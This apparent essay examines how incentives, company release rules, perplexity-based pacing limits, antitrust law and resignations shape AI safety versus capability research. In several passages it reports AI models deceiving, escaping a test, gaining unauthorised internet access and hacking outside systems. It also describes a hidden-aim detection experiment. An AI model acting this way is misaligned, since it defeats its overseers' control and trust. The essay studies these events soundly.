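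If changing a researcher's mind with money is expensive, the appeal of the problem itself might persuade her. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the part of safety research that comes closest to being technically sweet. Engineers can read every number in a neural network but usually can't say what the numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, tries to work out the procedure that the network has learned.

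In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It treated each number as an angle and combined the angles using identities from school trigonometry. Nobody needed a machine for this, but the answer was surprising, exact and possible to check. Nanda had also published a list of 200 open problems in the field, graded by difficulty so that newcomers could pick one they had a chance of solving. Kuhn thought that a settled science supplies its members with puzzles, and Nanda's list supplied them deliberately. Many of the problems needed only a small model and a modest computer, which also kept K low.

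*Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, is evidence that the field found this appealing. The experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box tests of models' behaviour, and governance research. Governance has few neat puzzles, so its inclusion suggests that they were not choosing by elegance alone. The sample was small, and everyone in it already took the danger from AI at least somewhat seriously. The interviews recorded what excited people, which may differ from what they worked on.

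Critics of interpretability worry that researchers pick the attractive part of a problem and then persuade themselves that it is the important part. An elegant explanation of how a small network adds numbers may never help anyone tell whether a large model is lying. When the 17 experts described their field's mistakes, they mentioned too much theory, insularity and neglect of policy more often than choosing attractive problems. But people who enjoy a problem are unlikely to notice that they have overrated it, so the experts' answers are weak evidence that the field has avoided this mistake.

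A better check is to test the attractive method against a dull one on a practical task. In March 2025 Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can read. The tool did worse than a much simpler and older technique at spotting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on it. The researchers had been drawn to a promising method, as the critics feared, but they tested it and published a result that went against their own work.

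That month Anthropic described an experiment that started from an important question, whether anyone could catch a model with a concealed purpose, and turned it into a puzzle with a known answer and a winner. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three teams could study the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone.

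Scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, is an important question, but research on it can drift toward improving general capabilities. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two datasets commonly used to study it, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 percent with general capability. They write that people increasingly used the term for work that improved models' mathematics. They are severe critics of this research, and better supervision may require better reasoning. Even so, a researcher who joined the field to keep advanced AI under control could end up working to raise scores on hard questions, which is well rewarded and easy to measure.

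In the two-project example, enjoyment alone would have to rise from 10 to more than 42 to bring the researcher back to the safety project. Raising her chance of success does more. If showing that the safety problem could be solved doubled her chance from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward would need to reach only about 84, instead of 167. If the problem also became twice as enjoyable, a reward of about 67 would be enough, only slightly more than the original 60. This is the best argument for feasibility proofs in safety, including small ones like the clock arithmetic. But she would still value an interpretability puzzle that protects nobody as much as one that exposes a dishonest model, if both were equally enjoyable, equally likely to work and brought the same credit.

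## Weakening the incentive

Prizes and good puzzles raise the value of safety work but leave capability work as attractive as before. Making capability work unattractive enough to change a researcher's choice also takes large changes. In the two-project example, once feasibility is proved, the researcher would return to the safety project only if the capability project's cost rose from 25 to more than 57, or its reward fell by more than half. During 2026, companies, conferences and individual researchers tried to raise that cost or cut that reward. Some also tried to debate a technology before it was shown to work, reversing the order Oppenheimer described.

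### Company rules

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. Staff measure them while developing a model and again before releasing it, and a model that reaches a set threshold needs stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

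The threshold applied only once the model could already do these things. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of the rules, had objected that a company that develops a model until it is critically dangerous and then stops has already made a critically dangerous model. It suggested stopping earlier, when further development could plausibly take the model past the threshold.

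After its agents broke out of a test that summer, OpenAI began to write rules for earlier stages of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration was for this to be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls for research, use by staff and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one of these stages to the next. During research it trains without a live internet connection, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI can halt its output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

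Most of these controls keep a dangerous model contained, but they don't stop anyone from making one. A model can learn to find security holes just as well offline. Only the documentation rule could prevent a capability from developing, and then only if OpenAI, which both writes and judges the documents, reads them and stops the run.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, eleven idle days would have cost about $150 million, but the company may have used the machines for other work. The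 pause briefly stopped capabilities from growing, but it was a reaction to an incident, so the argument about what to do still came after the model had shown what it could do.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the best evidence that a release rule can stop a company from releasing a model it wants to sell. But the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that time OpenAI spent fixing the faults.

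In the sum p × R + E − K, a release review raises K, because the documents and tests take time, and lowers R for models that fail. It can also make safety work more valuable. Suppose the researcher earns the reward only if the company releases her model, and the review passes half of all models. The capability project's value then falls from 45 to 15. Suppose also that a successful safety project would raise the pass rate from 50 to 90 percent. Since the capability project's p × R was 60 before the review, the extra 40 percentage points are worth 24 to the company. If the company adds all 24 to the reward for the safety project, that project's value rises from 13 to about 20, and she chooses it over the capability project at 15.

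This works only when the reward depends on release, and the reward for a showcase result doesn't. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with a model that Anthropic had not yet released. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof eleven days after it began training the model that found it. A review before release would not have reduced the attention either company received. A strict release rule could make showcase results more attractive, since they let a company advertise a model it isn't allowed to sell. To close this gap, a company would have to treat publishing a showcase result as a form of release and review it accordingly.

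Outsiders also need a way to know whether a company follows its own rules. In September Anthropic's chief executive promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November OpenAI announced a similar pilot with four organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

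Anthropic let METR estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Kahn reports that METR could not assess how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. That division is close to a direct measure of what the company works on, so an outside check on it would show whether any of these rules had changed the company's research.

### Agreements between rivals

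A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. It said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. An agreement would reduce the fear of being overtaken, because a company that expects its rivals to stop too would lose only time by stopping and would keep its place among them.

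On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In 2023 he thought calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak then to deceive or scheme in ways worth studying. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

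He did not name a number at which everyone should stop. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to choose one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word fragment in text it has not seen. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.99, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, gives a perplexity of 2.7, so the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which gives a perplexity of 2.1.

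Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, according to the passage quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Of all the measures tried in 2026, this comes closest to making developers argue about a capability before they achieve it. But Pachocki also wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be, whereas the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria could describe what they wanted others not to make.

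The measure is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models break text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per fragment. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's software splits the file into 1,300 fragments and the other's into 1,600, the losses per fragment are 0.92 and 0.75. With a limit of 0.76, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing by the length of the file instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test for all the companies.

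A more serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that produced o1. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

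OpenAI's history suggests that a cap on loss could miss a lot of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have easily built o1 and most of what followed. A change in how OpenAI split text into fragments may hide some improvement, but it would have to hide a great deal for the cap to have held these models back. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous route. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

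A company near the limit could also cheat by making its model look worse than it is, the opposite of cheating on a leaderboard. Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example. A model that can never write the letter Z gives zero probability to any fragment containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable in every other way. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also expect researchers to keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If the agreement then broke down, or somebody stole the methods, progress would jump. They still favour the proposal, because a delay is worth having even if some of it is lost later, and because companies could extend a first standard to cover more.

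Publishing a limit can also give competitors a target. They can see from OpenAI's graph how far the company has got and roughly where its chief scientist, Pachocki, expects the next leap in ability. Pachocki accepted this disadvantage because he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. Franck's committee faced a similar choice in 1945 over demonstrating the atomic bomb.

### The antitrust objection

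American antitrust law lets a company decide on its own to slow down but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly "than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers because it reduces what subscribers get for their money, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say the companies made this agreement largely in public, when the heads of the other three endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint consists largely of such statements.

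Amodei had expected the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that companies do not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Asking for regulation is therefore a fairly clear legal route, since a limit that a government imposes on everyone is not a private agreement.

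Endorsing an essay on social media falls short of agreeing on a limit. That may help the companies in court, but it also means they had not yet agreed on much. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something each company could adopt individually, which sounds legally safer. However, a company has little reason to bind itself unless the others do too, and the more openly it makes its promise conditional on theirs, the more the promises resemble a contract.

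The government has so far preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it deliberately light-touch and says its terms let the companies press ahead and police themselves. The accord provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. OpenAI wants more than that, at least on paper. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments for measures that "shift incentives" as part of a plan for slowing down.

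None of this had visibly slowed anyone by early December. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mainly because AI was doing more of the work, with a range of a 30 percent increase to a tripling. October was only weeks after Amodei's essay, so the estimate is little evidence of whether a real agreement would work, but it does show how quickly the companies were moving when they began to discuss one. No Chinese company signed the accord, and DeepSeek took about four months to match o1. If the American companies stopped and nobody else did, the most impressive results would probably start to come from elsewhere.

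### Rules on credit

Universities and conferences can change how much credit a researcher gets for a result, though they cannot tell a company what to train. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules after AI made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The new rules, described in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work.

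These rules make each paper more work and a weak one embarrassing, but submissions still roughly doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on the public list for 2027. There might have been many more without the limit, so the increase doesn't prove that the rule failed, but it suggests that having to explain a paper on video deters fewer people than the organisers may have hoped.

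For 2027, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, lets each author submit up to 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. This protects reviewers' time but makes it harder for unknown researchers to break in. One of the best things about leaderboards was that they made breaking in easier.

A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar limit for jobs. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist and blogger, reported in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that they want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well she understands them. A fourth recent paper would then not help her application, so she might as well spend the time understanding the other three. But a candidate who may show only three results has a stronger reason to pick famous problems, so the rule could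 make showcase work more attractive even as it reduces the number of minor papers. Testing her understanding works against this, since a famous theorem that she cannot explain would count against her.

Both measures are too new for their effects to be known, and neither applies to the companies. OpenAI published 372 results in October without needing a conference to accept them or a university to hire anyone. If academic rules make AI-generated proofs less rewarding for students and professors, companies may still publish them on their own websites, with less outside review.

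### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Refusal to work at such a company lowers p, its chance of success, by depriving it of people it needs. Those who leave also give up a salary and an interesting job. Many of the people Bengio was addressing had joined because they thought a dangerous technology was better in careful hands.

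How much a resignation achieves depends on what the person does. An engineer who improves the models lowers p by leaving, at least until the company replaces her. A safety researcher contributes less directly to capability, so her departure may slow the company very little and leave its models less safe. Suppose a company's tests miss a dangerous fault 20 percent of the time while she is there, 21 percent with an average replacement and 30 percent if nobody fills the job. If the company can easily replace her, her leaving raises the risk by one point. If many colleagues leave with her and the jobs stay empty, the risk rises by ten points, unless the company's rules forbid releasing a model without them. Mass resignation by safety staff is therefore much more effective at a company with such a rule, because it can hold up the release.

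The case for staying is that safety researchers need the newest models, which only a few companies have, and that people inside can argue with those who decide. Pachocki and Kaplan both signed the July statement, and four months later they published the most concrete exchange so far about where to stop. It included training figures from their companies that neither could have disclosed as an outsider.

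But their companies kept training models while they wrote, and efforts to influence a company from inside can fail completely. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave those warnings had stayed and spoken up, as advocates of staying recommend, but that was not enough.

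At Los Alamos, neither Joseph Rotblat's departure nor the doubts of colleagues who stayed stopped the project. Unlike Rotblat, Jacob Coxon could explain in public why he was leaving, but Anthropic still helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

Embedded assessment lets researchers leave a company's payroll and still study its models. An assessor from METR or Apollo Research can inspect a company's work without depending on it for promotion, although the company still decides what she may see and publish. Engineers' power to slow a company by refusing capabilities work may not last. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, each researcher who refuses withholds a smaller share of the work every month, and a walkout in 2028 would slow a company less than one today.
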